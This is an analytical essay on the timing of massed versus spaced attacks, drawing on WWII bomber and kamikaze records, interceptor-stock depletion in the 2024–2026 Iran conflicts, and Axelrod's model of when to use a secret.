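The b/c term in the formula assumes that the defence can shoot down only a fixed number of bombers per hour, however densely they fly. This described the boxes fairly well, but Germany stopped depending on them. In July 1943 Bomber Command began dropping Window, strips of tinfoil that looked like aircraft on radar. German commanders responded by sending fighters to the target area to find bombers on their own. By early 1944 these fighters were flying inside the stream, where a fighter that had shot down one bomber might find the next close by, so a denser stream could make bombers easier to find.

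Bomber Command first responded by concentrating its bombers further. On the scientists' advice, it raised the planned rate over the target from about ten aircraft a minute to 30. Raids longer than 35 minutes lost a larger share of their aircraft, and bombers at the rear of the stream were more vulnerable than those at the front. At Cologne, by contrast, the last wave had lost the fewest. One explanation is that free-ranging fighters needed time to gather, so later bombers met more of them.

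As losses rose in early 1944, many people doubted whether concentrating the bombers still made sense. The scientists replied that scattering them would only expose them again to ground-controlled fighters, which they calculated had shot down about as many aircraft from a similar force as the free-ranging fighters were now shooting down. They recommended splitting the long stream into several small, compact forces that would attack different targets on the same night. Each force would still pass quickly, but the fighters would have no single stream to join.

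On 30–31 March 1944, Bomber Command sent 795 aircraft to Nuremberg and lost 95, or 12 per cent, three times the rate at Cologne. The force flew a long straight leg across Germany in moonlight, which gave the fighters time to find it and enough light to see it. The Air Ministry history says that Bomber Command did not follow the new tactics at Nuremberg or in a Berlin raid that month, and that losses otherwise declined steadily. Nuremberg shows that a concentrated stream could still suffer very badly, but the moonlight and the route make it a poor test of concentration alone.

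In June 1944 the scientists proposed two plans for attacking the Ruhr during the short, light summer nights. Both sent six groups of 50 aircraft along different routes, which in the first plan were spread over a front of about 300 miles. In one plan the groups attacked in succession, and in the other they all attacked within 12 minutes. The commander approved both. So the scientists did not treat simultaneous arrival over the target as essential once the routes were far enough apart.

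It is hard to say how much of the change in losses came from timing. The bombers received Gee, a radio navigation aid, in March 1942, and without it they could hardly have kept to the Cologne timetable. Later navigation aids narrowed the stream further. In *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, O'Dell, an RAF officer, describes the night offensive as a race for technical supremacy and the first intensive use of electronic warfare. According to the Air Ministry history, the tactics of 1944 reached their full value only when large-scale jamming became feasible after the Normandy landings.

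The best evidence for timing is therefore the scientists' first comparison. It appears to predate Gee and certainly predates Window, so neither is likely to explain the result. However, the history gives neither the loss rates nor the number of raids for that comparison. The history also relies mainly on the research sections' accounts of their own work, including the section that had argued for concentration. Timing probably reduced losses to the controlled fighters of 1942, but by an unknown amount, and the decline in losses later in the war had several causes.

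### The mass raids off Okinawa

A kamikaze pilot tried to crash his aircraft, usually carrying a bomb, into a ship. Japan began these attacks in the Philippines in October 1944, using small groups. From April to June 1945 it sent ten mass raids, called *kikusui* or "floating chrysanthemums", against the fleet off Okinawa to saturate its defence. The Center for Naval Analyses' *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II* gives the number of suicide sorties and of ships sunk or damaged for each raid. The last column is calculated from those figures.

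| Dates in 1945 | Suicide sorties | Ships sunk | Ships damaged | Ships sunk or damaged per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 April | 355 | 4 | 24 | 7.9 |
| 12–13 April | 185 | 1 | 14 | 8.1 |
| 15–16 April | 165 | 1 | 9 | 6.1 |
| 27–28 April | 115 | 0 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 3–4 May | 125 | 3 | 14 | 13.6 |
| 10–11 May | 150 | 0 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 24–25 May | 165 | 1 | 9 | 6.1 |
| 27–28 May | 110 | 1 | 6 | 6.4 |
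| 3–7 June | 50 | 0 | 7 | 14.0 |
| 21–22 June | 45 | 0 | 5 | 11.1 |
| All ten | 1,465 | 11 | 102 | 7.7 |

The largest raid damaged the most ships, but its rate per aircraft was no better than average. The two smallest raids had higher rates, but they sank or damaged only 12 ships between them, so chance could explain the difference.

Comparing the mass raids with the small attacks during the same campaign would be more useful, but the records lack the necessary damage figures. Japan flew another 185 suicide sorties between the mass raids and 250 from Formosa, now Taiwan, and the Center for Naval Analyses study lists the damage from both as unavailable.

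Subtracting the mass raids from the campaign total does not give a reliable sinking rate for the smaller attacks. Suicide aircraft sank 25 ships in the whole campaign, 11 of them in the mass raids. That would leave 14 for the other 435 sorties, more than four times the rate of the mass raids. According to the study, however, the two totals are inconsistent, since the mass raids made up more than three-quarters of all sorties but fewer than half of the sinkings. If the list of mass raids omits some sinkings, the apparent advantage of the small attacks could disappear.

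The mass raids were not simultaneous either. The first lasted 36 hours and averaged about ten suicide aircraft an hour. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Kikusui No. 5* calls "mass" a bit of a misnomer, because the Japanese had learned to stagger their attacks in time, height, speed and direction. Some pilots flew alone, but most attacked in groups of six or seven. Comparing the mass raids with the attacks between them would therefore have meant comparing large staggered attacks with smaller ones.

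A rougher comparison is with the Philippines, where 174 of 650 sorties (27 per cent) hit a ship or crashed close enough to damage one. At Okinawa, 279 of 1,900 did so (15 per cent). Total damage rose, but each aircraft became less effective. Saturation should have made each one more effective. The Center for Naval Analyses attributes the fall to less experienced pilots, poorer aircraft and better American defences. It estimates that anti-aircraft fire stopped 46 per cent of the kamikazes that reached the fleet in the Philippines and 68 per cent at Okinawa. An improvement that large could hide a real benefit of massing aircraft.

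Monthly figures are also hard to interpret. The U.S. Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* (1945) reports that 27 per cent of the pilots who tried to crash into ships succeeded in April 1945, the month of the largest raids, and 40 per cent in May. But in May the pilots attacked almost exclusively at dawn and dusk, when the Navy had fewer fighters in the air. The Navy's counts for both months were also incomplete.

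### A destroyer facing several attackers

The evidence for saturation is better at the scale of a single ship. The Navy stationed destroyers 40 to 75 miles from the landing area as radar pickets, to give early warning and direct fighters to approaching aircraft. The pickets were too far apart to support one another, and many inexperienced pilots attacked the first sizeable ship they found, which was often a picket.

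The U.S. Navy summary concluded that one destroyer could direct fighters against no more than two raids at a time and could successfully fight only one with its guns. It needed at least four of its 5-inch guns firing at an aircraft to have a reasonable chance of stopping it. If two aircraft approached from different directions, the captain could divide the guns and defend weakly against both, or concentrate on one and hope to finish in time to engage the other.

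On 11 May 1945 the destroyer *Hugh W. Hadley* was on picket duty off Okinawa with another destroyer, the *Evans*, and four small support craft. The *Hadley*'s fighter-direction officer estimated that 156 aircraft were approaching in five groups. Twelve American fighters met them and shot down perhaps 40 or 50. The captain's report appears in the U.S. Navy's *Radar Pickets and Methods of Combating Suicide Attacks Off Okinawa* (1945).

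From about 7.55 a.m., groups of four to six aircraft attacked each destroyer. The *Hadley* shot down 12 between 8.30 and 9.00. High-speed manoeuvres had left the *Evans* about three miles away, and the attacks kept the two ships apart. At 9.00 the *Evans* was out of action. At 9.20 ten aircraft attacked the *Hadley* together, four from each side of the bow and two from behind. The captain reported that all ten were destroyed, but a bomb, a piloted glide bomb and two suicide aircraft hit the ship, which lost power and began to flood.

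The *Hadley* had survived more than an hour of attacks by smaller groups before ten aircraft attacking at once disabled her. This is consistent with saturation of her defences, but by then the crew were tired and had fought alone for 20 minutes. The estimate of 156 aircraft in one morning exceeds the 150 suicide sorties that the table lists for the whole two-day raid, though the estimate may include escorts.

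The U.S. Navy summary gives some support from a larger sample. From February to April 1945, 86 per cent of the suicide aircraft attacking the fast carriers of Task Force 58 missed because of anti-aircraft fire or pilot error, compared with 68 per cent of those attacking other ships. The summary lists the lack of coordinated attacks by large groups on the task force as one reason, along with better gunnery, faster ships and more training, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

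### Fighter patrols and the groups they missed

Massing had less effect on the fighters than on a destroyer's guns. The Navy analysed raids of three to 18 aircraft on its fast carriers between October 1944 and February 1945. The first fighters to intercept a raid shot down about 60 per cent of it, even when heavily outnumbered. The Japanese formation usually then broke up into scattered aircraft that offered little resistance. Sending more fighters brought down few additional aircraft.

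The patrols therefore removed a share of each raid they met rather than a fixed number, so massing aircraft gained the attackers little against them. The raids were small, though, and the result may not hold when hundreds arrive.

The distance of the interception from the fleet mattered much more than numbers. The Navy calculated that when a raid outnumbered the defending fighters four to one, 2 per cent of the attackers reached the ships if the fighters intercepted them 50 miles out, and 50 per cent if they did so at ten miles. Aircraft that survived a distant interception had to find the fleet by themselves, and few managed it.

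More than half of the aircraft that reached the fast carriers came from groups that the patrols never sighted. Cloud probably hid most of them. Some formations divided before the attack and approached from several directions and heights, so that the defence might detect one or two groups while another got through. Attackers that arrived together from different directions could therefore overload or distract the people searching for them, even if the fighters could have intercepted more aircraft.

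The Navy strengthened the pickets by adding a second destroyer and small gun-armed craft at the stations under heaviest attack, and later assigned dedicated fighters to exposed pickets. The U.S. Navy summary recommended a full division of destroyers at each station under its regular commander, even if that meant having fewer stations. The fast carriers already ran their pickets this way. Fighters working with the carriers' picket group shot down 86 aircraft, and the group's guns shot down another 27. Two of the group's destroyers were damaged and none sank.

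### Pilots as a substitute for machines

The Center for Naval Analyses began its study because missiles had sunk an Israeli destroyer in October 1967. The Navy wondered whether a missile guided by an "electronic brain" would behave much like a kamikaze. The comparison is sound in one respect, since a controller who can direct only one interception at a time, or a ship that can fight only one attacker, has the same limit whether a person or a computer is steering the attacker.

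The bomber figures need more careful interpretation because they count aircraft lost rather than aircraft that got through the defence. A bomber shot down on its way home had already attacked its target, which an attacker using one-way drones would count as a success. The loss rate at Nuremberg therefore does not measure the share of bombers that the defence stopped before they could attack.

Kamikaze pilots did fly one way, but their results depended on human navigation. A drone that can still find its position after evading an interceptor may continue to its target, whereas a poorly trained pilot would have got lost. The 2 per cent figure for interceptions at 50 miles could therefore be much too low for such drones. But if jamming prevents them from navigating, they may all get lost at once.

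Pilots could also choose their targets during the attack, with mixed results. Only about 3 per cent of the kamikazes in the study's Okinawa sample attacked aircraft carriers, compared with 15 per cent in the Philippines. A pre-programmed weapon would not have turned aside for the first destroyer it met, as some pilots did. But pilots also often attacked ships that others had already damaged. Five aircraft hit the *Aaron Ward* on 3 May, and four hit the *Evans* on 11 May. Autonomous weapons can do this only if they can recognise a damaged target or transmit that information to one another.

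## Limited stocks: how repeated attacks drain interceptors

A defence that can keep up with every attacker may still run out of interceptors. An engagement channel is free again within seconds or minutes, but an interceptor works only once. A defence is exhausted when it has run out of interceptors, working equipment or rested crews. Crews can recover in days and mechanics can often repair a launcher, but a new interceptor can take years to arrive, so the stock of interceptors is often the tightest limit over a long campaign.

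### Hits against a limited stock

In the salvo model, an attack of S missiles in k equal salvos scores S − kD hits, where D is the most that the defence can stop in each salvo. If the defence has only M interceptors and each stops one missile, the total becomes:

hits = S − min(kD, M)

Here min means the smaller of the two numbers, and a negative result counts as zero. The table gives the hits for 60 missiles against a defence that can stop 20 at a time.

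| Interceptors in stock | One salvo of 60 | Two salvos of 30 | Three salvos of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

With 20 interceptors in stock, splitting the attack costs the attacker nothing. With more, it reduces the hits only until the stock runs out.

The number of interceptors the defence has left also matters. If it starts with 60, a single salvo scores 40 hits and leaves 40 interceptors unfired. Three salvos score no hits but use up all 60 interceptors, so if the attacker has another 60 missiles, all of them will hit. The attacker then scores 60 hits with 120 missiles, compared with 80 if it had fired them in two salvos of 60.

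Using the same missiles both to drain a defence and to hit its targets is therefore wasteful in this model. Draining makes more sense with weapons that cost much less than the missiles that follow. If 60 cheap drones use up the interceptors, the next 60 missiles score 60 hits instead of 40.

### Firing again only at survivors

Real interceptors sometimes miss. Suppose each has a 0.7 chance of stopping its target. If the crew fires two at once, both miss with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so the defence stops 91 per cent of attackers and uses two interceptors on each. If the crew has time to fire one, check the result and fire a second only after a miss (shoot-look-shoot), it needs the second in only 30 per cent of cases. The defence still stops 91 per cent of attackers but uses an average of 1.3 interceptors on each, so sixty interceptors are enough for about 46 attackers instead of 30.

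An attacker who spaces out an attack to drain the defender's stock of interceptors also gives the crew time to use that stock carefully. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* (Atkinson and Kress, 2025) analyses this trade-off. In its model, attackers arrive one at a time, and the crew has a fixed number of chances to fire at each before it reaches the target. The crew wants to let few attackers through and use few interceptors, and must decide how many to fire at each chance.

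The probability that an attacker gets through is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one interceptor succeeds and N is the most interceptors the crew will fire at one attacker. Dividing the N shots into stages does not change this probability, but it uses fewer interceptors on average because the crew can stop after a hit. With p = 0.7 and N = 4, fewer than 1 per cent of attackers get through. Firing all four at once uses four interceptors per attacker, firing one and then three uses 1.9 on average, and firing one, one and then two uses 1.48.

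Most of the saving comes from the first look. Atkinson and Kress find the same pattern in their calculations and suggest that adding further looks may not be worthwhile. They also prove that salvos in an efficient sequence never get smaller, because the crew often won't need the later ones. In *Optimizing VLS Firing Policy*, a thesis they supervised, Templin (2021) concludes that the best way to save interceptors is to gain more chances to fire, for instance by detecting attackers earlier or checking results faster.

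Jamming and lasers change when it is best to fire interceptors. If the defence can use them without limit, the crew may do better to hold its interceptors until the last chance, because jamming or a laser may stop the attacker first. But a drone that has lost its guidance may keep flying for a while, and a crew that doesn't notice the loss may waste an interceptor on it.

When the stock is certain to run out, the best policy is instead to fire one interceptor at a time, which gives an expected Mp kills. Sixty interceptors with a 0.7 chance each stop 42 attackers on average. Firing them in pairs stops only about 27, because one interceptor is wasted whenever both would have succeeded.

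The crew can reach 42 without a second look. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that when a defence must fire everything in one salvo, spreading the interceptors as evenly as possible minimises the expected number of attackers that get through. The first shot at an attacker has a 0.7 chance of destroying it, while a second simultaneous shot raises that chance by only 0.21. Moving an interceptor from a target that has two to a target that has none therefore always helps.

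Poor allocation can waste much of a stock. In one of Hong's examples, a defence fires 21 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of success, at ten attackers. If it spreads them evenly, 3.7 per cent of attackers get through, compared with 17.4 per cent if it assigns them at random. In another example, 18 interceptors with a 0.9 chance each face 20 attackers, and 19 per cent get through with even spreading, compared with 44 per cent with random assignment.

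If a defence has too few interceptors, a slow attack does not let it make more kills. A slow attack helps the defence most when interceptors outnumber attackers. With 60 interceptors against 30 attackers, the defence stops 91 per cent whether the attack is simultaneous or slow, but a slow attack lets it use shoot-look-shoot, which leaves about 21 interceptors for the next raid.

The crew rarely knows how many attackers are still to come. Firing single shots lets extra attackers through needlessly if the attack ends with interceptors unused, but firing pairs may exhaust the stock if the attack continues. Atkinson and Kress allow for this by making the number of attackers random, but their main examples have 10 to 20 attackers against a stock of 100. They consider running out the less realistic case, since attackers often fire fewer than ten weapons in the period of interest. That may be fair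 for one ship on one day, but a national stock has to last for a whole campaign.

### Deliveries against use

A stock falls only while use exceeds deliveries. If a defence starts with M interceptors, uses u a day and receives r a day, the stock lasts M/(u − r) days.

Suppose a defence has 600 interceptors, receives two more a day and fires two at each incoming weapon. If 16 weapons arrive each day, the stock lasts 20 days and the attacker needs 320 weapons to exhaust it. At six a day, the stock lasts 60 days and the attacker needs 360. At one a day, deliveries match use and the stock never runs out. If the slower pace also lets the defence fire a second interceptor only when the first misses (shoot-look-shoot), exhausting the stock at six a day takes about 103 days and 620 weapons. An attacker who spreads out a campaign of attrition may therefore need many more weapons to exhaust the defence.

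Actual deliveries are so slow that this effect almost disappears in a short war. The United States and its allies rely mainly on two ground-launched interceptors, Patriot and the longer-range THAAD, against ballistic missiles. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts production of the latest Patriot interceptor at about 650 a year, of which US forces receive half, or about 27 a month. According to CSIS estimates in Small Wars Journal, US forces used 1,060 to 1,430 Patriots from a stock of 2,330 during the first 39 days of the war with Iran in 2026, which is at least as many each day as they normally receive in a month.

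Ordering more interceptors does not refill stocks quickly. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* puts the time from budget request to final delivery at about 52 months. Park estimates that US stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors will take at least three years to return to their pre-war levels, and writes that the shortage is now one of time rather than money.

In a frequently quoted comparison, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran could make 100 missiles a month and the United States only "six or seven interceptors", according to Semafor's *Gulf officials insist weapons systems are well stocked amid questions* (2026). The comparison needs care because his interceptor figure is close to THAAD production alone (96 a year, or eight a month), while Patriot production is more than 50 a month.

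Because resupply takes years, attacks many months apart can drain the same stock. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, US forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors in defence of Israel, about a quarter of their supply, according to two unnamed sources cited in JINSA's *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors*. CSIS puts the number above 150. The next war began eight months later, before production could have replaced the interceptors.

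Attacks by different countries can also deplete a shared supply of interceptors. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) describes Ukraine urgently seeking Patriots against Russian ballistic missiles while the Iran war drained arsenals in the United States and the Gulf. Russia and Iran did not need to coordinate, because their opponents drew on the same production lines.

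### The price of an interceptor and the value of its target

Commentators often compare the price of a drone with the price of the missile that shoots it down. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* uses a price of $35,000 for a Shahed, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $3.9 million, or 110 times as much. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* (2025) argues from such figures that an attacker can win by continuing to fire until the defence runs out of money and supplies.

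The comparison leaves out what the defender is protecting. Let V be the average damage a drone would do if nobody fired at it, c the cost of an interceptor and p its chance of success. Firing is worth the money when pV is greater than c. If c is $4 million and p is 0.8, this is true when V exceeds $5 million. For a power station that stands to lose $50 million, the interceptor prevents $40 million in damage on average. The drone's price does not affect this decision, but it does affect how many more drones the attacker can send.

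But c is the right cost only if the defence can buy another interceptor in time. Otherwise, the cost of firing is the damage that interceptor would, on average, have prevented later. Suppose a crew has one interceptor left. A drone is about to do $20 million of damage, and there is an even chance that a missile will arrive tomorrow and do $100 million of damage. With p at 0.8, firing now saves $16 million on average, and waiting saves $40 million. The crew should let the drone through, even though the purchase price alone would justify shooting it down.

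A weapon's price is also a poor guide to what the attacker pays per target hit. The CSIS analysis of Russian strikes up to December 2024 found that fewer than 10 per cent of Shaheds hit their targets, so each target struck cost Russia about $350,000. By the same method, the figure for Russia's most cost-effective missile was about $1 million. The drone figure is uncertain because the data include decoys, and a large missile usually does more damage per hit than a drone.

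Comparing the whole American bill for Patriots with the price of Iranian drones would be misleading, because many of the Patriots were fired at ballistic missiles that had no cheap countermeasure. In March 2026, The Conversation described the Gulf states as relying heavily on Patriots even against drones. CSIS concluded in April that the Gulf states might have done so in the first days, but that US forces had rarely used their most expensive interceptors against drones. US forces instead used helicopters, aircraft guns and air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each.

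A high interception rate can hide the drain on a defence's resources. Rázusová (2026) points out in *UAV Saturation and Air Defense Adaptation* that a defence may destroy most of what it faces and still be in trouble if it uses scarce missiles and trained people to do so.

### Israel and the Red Sea, 2024 and 2025

Iran's first two attacks on Israel were single raids. In April 2024 it launched about 300 drones and missiles in one day, and in October about 200 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, according to Atkinson and Kress's paper. Mint's *Iran’s Missile Barrage Tests Whether US Has Enough Interceptors* gives an estimate of $1.1 billion for the April defence, which Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Jordan mounted over a few hours. That is nearly $4 million for each weapon Iran launched.

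Neither raid seriously tested whether repeated attacks could exhaust the defenders' interceptors. The raids were about six months apart, and US ships fired only four to seven SM-3 interceptors, which are used against ballistic missiles, in the first, according to CSIS.

In the war of June 2025, by contrast, Iran attacked repeatedly over twelve days. Israel had struck first, so it could expect retaliation. The Strategist describes coordinated barrages of 100 to 200 drones alongside missiles and says that 10 to 20 per cent of the weapons penetrated, but cites no source for that figure. Besides the THAAD interceptors, the US fired about 80 SM-3s from ships, more than ten times as many as in April 2024.

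Hindustan Times' *Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran’s Counterattack* reports that Israel had to ration its interceptors towards the end. Semafor, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that Israel let some missiles hit civilian areas to protect strategic sites. A shortage can thus let weapons through long before the last interceptor is gone. In the example where each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of success, firing one shot per attacker instead of two raises the share of attackers that get through from 9 to 30 per cent. An attacker that the crew doesn't fire at has a 100 per cent chance of getting through, unless it would have missed anyway.

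In the Red Sea, the number of interceptors on each ship limited the defence. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen allied with Iran, severely restricted shipping there with missile attacks. According to Atkinson and Kress, the United States spent over $1 billion on munitions for missile defence in 2023 and 2024, but they don't give a separate figure for the Red Sea. A warship that runs out of interceptors can't defend anyone until it has sailed to port and reloaded, which Templin explains takes several days and sometimes involves waiting for other ships.

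In an invented example, a ship carries 40 interceptors, faces four missiles a day and needs ten days to reload. If it fires two interceptors at each missile, it lasts five days, so the navy needs three ships to keep one on station. The attackers can thus keep two ships away from the fight without coming close to saturating the third. If the ship uses shoot-look-shoot and averages 1.3 interceptors per missile, it lasts nearly eight days, and the navy needs an average of 2.3 ships.

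### The Gulf in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired back almost immediately at Israel, US bases and several Gulf states. It launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, according to CSIS. After a week, drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and missile launches by 90 per cent. The first phase lasted 39 days.

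The United Arab Emirates (UAE) Ministry of Defence published running totals that show the spacing in more detail. The radio station Hit 96.7 reported the totals for the first day and for a Tuesday, probably 10 March. The other totals come from Al Jundi's *Ministry of Defence*, Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (Janes, 2026) and Aletihad's *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles* (2026). The table gives the differences between successive totals.

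| Period in 2026 | Ballistic missiles | Per day | Drones | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day, from 28 February | 137 | 137 | 209 | 209 |
| Next two days, to 2 March | 37 | 19 | 480 | 240 |
| 3 March | 12 | 12 | 123 | 123 |
| 4 to about 10 March | 76 | 11 | 663 | 95 |
| About 11 to 31 March | 171 | 8 | 502 | 24 |
| 1 to 6 April | 86 | 14 | 233 | 39 |

The early totals count weapons detected and the later ones count weapons engaged, so the series may not be perfectly consistent. Still, Iran clearly began with one day of very heavy missile attacks and two even heavier days of drone attacks, then kept up a much lighter attack for weeks.

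The share of weapons that got through was not noticeably larger on the heavier days. On the first day, 14 of 209 drones, or 6.7 per cent, came down in the country or its waters. The share was 6.3 per cent over the next two days and 5.9 per cent from then until about 10 March. None of the first 174 ballistic missiles landed on Emirati territory. The ministry reported that 161 were destroyed and 13 fell into the sea. The crews may have left some of those 13 alone because they posed no danger. By about 10 March two missiles had landed, although far fewer were arriving each day.

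These figures come from the defender, and at least one headline overstated the number of interceptions. Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 137 missiles, 209 drones* (2026) gives the number detected on the first day as the number intercepted, but reports in its text that five of the missiles fell into the sea. Daily totals also don't show how close together the weapons arrived. An average of 240 drones a day could have been a steady ten an hour or a few dense waves. The data are therefore better evidence about exhaustion than about saturation.

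On or about Tuesday 10 March, the UAE stopped only 26 of 35 drones in a small raid. Nine got past, compared with about two at the rate of the preceding days. Crews may have been saving interceptors. Becca Wasser of the Center for a New American Security had predicted in the Hindustan Times report that the Gulf states would keep their best interceptors for ballistic missiles and accept that more drones would get through. But this was only one day, and the drones' routes or the weather could also explain the result.

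Defenders usually fire two or three interceptors at each ballistic missile, so the 174 missiles of the first three days would have required about 350 to 520 interceptors. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the University of Oslo, calculated that the UAE had ordered fewer than 1,000. Bahrain had ordered fewer than 100 and had already reported 70 incoming missiles. Hoffmann thought the Gulf states could keep intercepting missiles at that rate for a week at most, and probably for only a couple of days.

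The defence nevertheless continued. By 6 April the UAE had engaged 519 ballistic missiles. At two or three interceptors per missile, that would have taken more interceptors than the UAE had ordered in total. US forces fired some of the interceptors, and crews may have fired fewer at each missile. Most importantly, Iran did not sustain the pace of attack on which Hoffmann's warning was based. CSIS attributes the fall in interceptor use to the fall in Iranian attacks.

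Stars and Stripes (2026) reports new CSIS estimates that by the end of July the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of the pre-war number, and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452. CSIS bases these estimates on public budget documents, reported use and production rates. Army Times (2026) notes that the Pentagon has not confirmed them.

A ceasefire agreed in June had collapsed by then. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park found that Iran was launching at a lower rate than before the April ceasefire, and that interception rates remained high. Some attacks had caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but they had not reduced US and coalition operations. Park expected the shortage of interceptors to force commanders to take more risks in choosing what to intercept.

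On the evidence so far, repeated attacks drained the stock of interceptors without defeating the defence. The greater harm may be to the United States' ability to fight a war with China, which would require the same interceptors. Whether Iran succeeded depends on whether it was trying to destroy targets in the Gulf or to weaken the United States more generally.

### Launchers lost between waves

The attacker's stocks run down as well. Missiles need launchers, and the interval between two waves gives the defender time to find and destroy them. Suppose an attacker has L launchers, each fires one missile per wave, and the defender destroys a fraction f of those remaining after every wave. Over k waves, the attacker fires:

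L × (1 − (1 − f)^k) / f

With 100 launchers and f = 0.3, the four waves contain 100, 70, 49 and 34 missiles, a total of 253, compared with 400 if every launcher had survived. Hits fall by a larger proportion. If the defence can stop 40 missiles in each wave and has enough interceptors, the attacker scores 60, 30, 9 and 0 hits, or 99 in total, compared with 240 if every launcher had survived.

The attacker in this example cannot avoid the problem by firing all 400 missiles together, because it has only 100 launchers. It can shorten the interval so the defender destroys fewer, but crews need time to reload and move. Drones are less constrained. The Conversation describes them as much easier and less risky to launch than missiles.

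Iran's missile salvos shrank during the war of June 2025. Losing launchers or saving missiles for a longer war could explain this. In February 2026, Western officials estimated that Iran had well over 2,000 missiles able to reach the Gulf, according to the Hindustan Times. At Rubio's rate of 100 a month, Iran would have built about 800 of them since June. If both figures are roughly right, Iran still had more than 1,000 missiles when the June war ended.

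That suggests Iran was not simply running out of missiles, but does not settle the question. Many missiles that can reach the Gulf cannot reach Israel, so the usable stock in June may have been much smaller. Iran could also have had plenty of missiles but too few launchers. The two explanations can both apply, because a commander who risks losing a launcher each time it fires has reason to use it less often.

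The 2026 campaign gives slightly more support to rationing. If the loss of launchers had been the only cause of the decline, drones should have been much less affected than missiles, yet launches of both fell steeply within a week. American and Israeli strikes on drone stocks and commanders could also explain this initial fall. The number of ballistic missiles fired at the UAE later recovered, from an average of about seven a day between roughly 11 and 27 March to about 14 a day from 28 March to 6 April. Iran must therefore have been holding some capacity in reserve, repairing or replacing launchers, or moving its fire from other targets to the UAE.

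By November the attacks were small and irregular. *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (Alashray, 2026) reports that on 18 November Bahrain intercepted Iranian attacks for the third time that week, while Kuwait faced its first since September. The day before, US aircraft had fired on an Iranian missile launch site. Over nine months of war, the gaps between attacks had given the United States many chances to strike launchers, but Iran could still use those that remained.

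## Surprise, and what a defender learns between attacks

A long campaign drains the attacker as well as the defender. It uses up the attacker's missiles and launchers, and also surprise, which no factory can replace. A method of attack that the defender has never met works best the first time, because afterwards the defender knows what to look for. Every agent that arrives before the defender has understood the method and reacted can benefit from surprise, but later agents may get no benefit.

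### When to spend a secret

Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) treats double agents, cracked codes, spies, new weapons and sudden changes of routine as the same kind of resource. Using any of them usually risks revealing it. A general who acts on a decoded message may win today's battle, but the enemy may then change the code before a more important battle.

The stakes, meaning how much a success would be worth, vary from one occasion to the next, and the holder of such a resource doesn't know what future stakes will be. Waiting for larger stakes is risky, since the enemy may catch the spy or change the code for unrelated reasons. Axelrod proved that the best policy for this type of problem is to set a threshold and use the resource on the first occasion when the stakes reach it.

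A dice game in the article shows how to find the threshold. Under one set of rules that reproduces Axelrod's figures, the player pays $3.50 a roll and receives $3 a point on whichever roll the player chooses to stop. Stopping on the first roll nets $7 on average. Holding out for a three or better takes an average of 1.5 rolls and yields an average of 4.5 points, for a net gain of $13.50 − $5.25, or $8.25. No other threshold does better. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost more than the prize.

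The same reasoning applies to an attack that depends on a secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using the secret is worth 10 on one occasion in ten and 1 on all the others, and that using it always gives it away. An unused secret keeps 0.95 of its value from one occasion to the next, because there is a 5 per cent chance that the defender discovers it. Let V be the value of the secret, before the stakes are known, to an attacker who holds out for a 10:

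V = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V

This gives V = 6.9. If today's stakes are 1, waiting is worth 0.95 × 6.9, or about 6.6, so the attacker does far better to wait. If the secret keeps only half its value each time, V falls to 1.8 and waiting is worth 0.9, so the attacker does better to use it now. The two choices are equally good when the secret keeps about 53 per cent of its value each time.

The attacker also has less reason to wait if one use rarely reveals the secret. In the 0.95 case, once the risk of exposure per use falls below about 6 per cent, the attacker does best to use the secret on every occasion, however small. A raid by a familiar type of drone is an extreme case, because the defender already knows the method and secrecy gives the attacker no reason to hold the raid back for a more important occasion.

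Axelrod points out that occasions to use a secret are rare in peacetime, so if the risk of discovery is constant per year, the secret loses more value between one occasion and the next. In a long peace, the holder therefore has reason to use it for lesser purposes, such as influencing the other side's defence spending. The threshold rule may not be the best policy when the stakes on one occasion help to predict the stakes on the next.

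The model takes the stakes as given, but an attacker with many agents can raise them. Ten agents that rely on one secret can all benefit from it if they arrive together, but if they arrive one at a time and the first gives the method away, the other nine get nothing from it. This argument for simultaneity does not depend on the number of guns or interceptors.

Axelrod concludes that a defender's leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes become large. A double agent may send true reports for years before sending a false one that matters, so a good record when the stakes are low is weak evidence about what will happen when they are high. He also suggests that better observation may increase the potential for deception. Axelrod (2014) later adapted the model to the timing of cyber attacks.

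### What each side learns from the first attack

Suppose ten attacks each succeed with probability 0.3. After each one, there is an even chance that the defender works out a countermeasure, which cuts the success of all later attacks to 0.05. If all ten arrive together, the defender has no time to learn, and three succeed on average. If they arrive one at a time, the average is:

10 × 0.05 + 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁹) ≈ 1.0

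The first term is what ten attacks achieve against a defender who knows the method. The second adds the 0.25 that each attack gains when the defender doesn't know the method, multiplied by the chance that the defender still doesn't know it. Spacing the attacks out reduces the number of successes by two-thirds. The chance of at least one success falls less, from 97 to 65 per cent. If the defender learns more slowly, with only a one-in-ten chance of learning from each attack, the sequence yields 2.1 successes.

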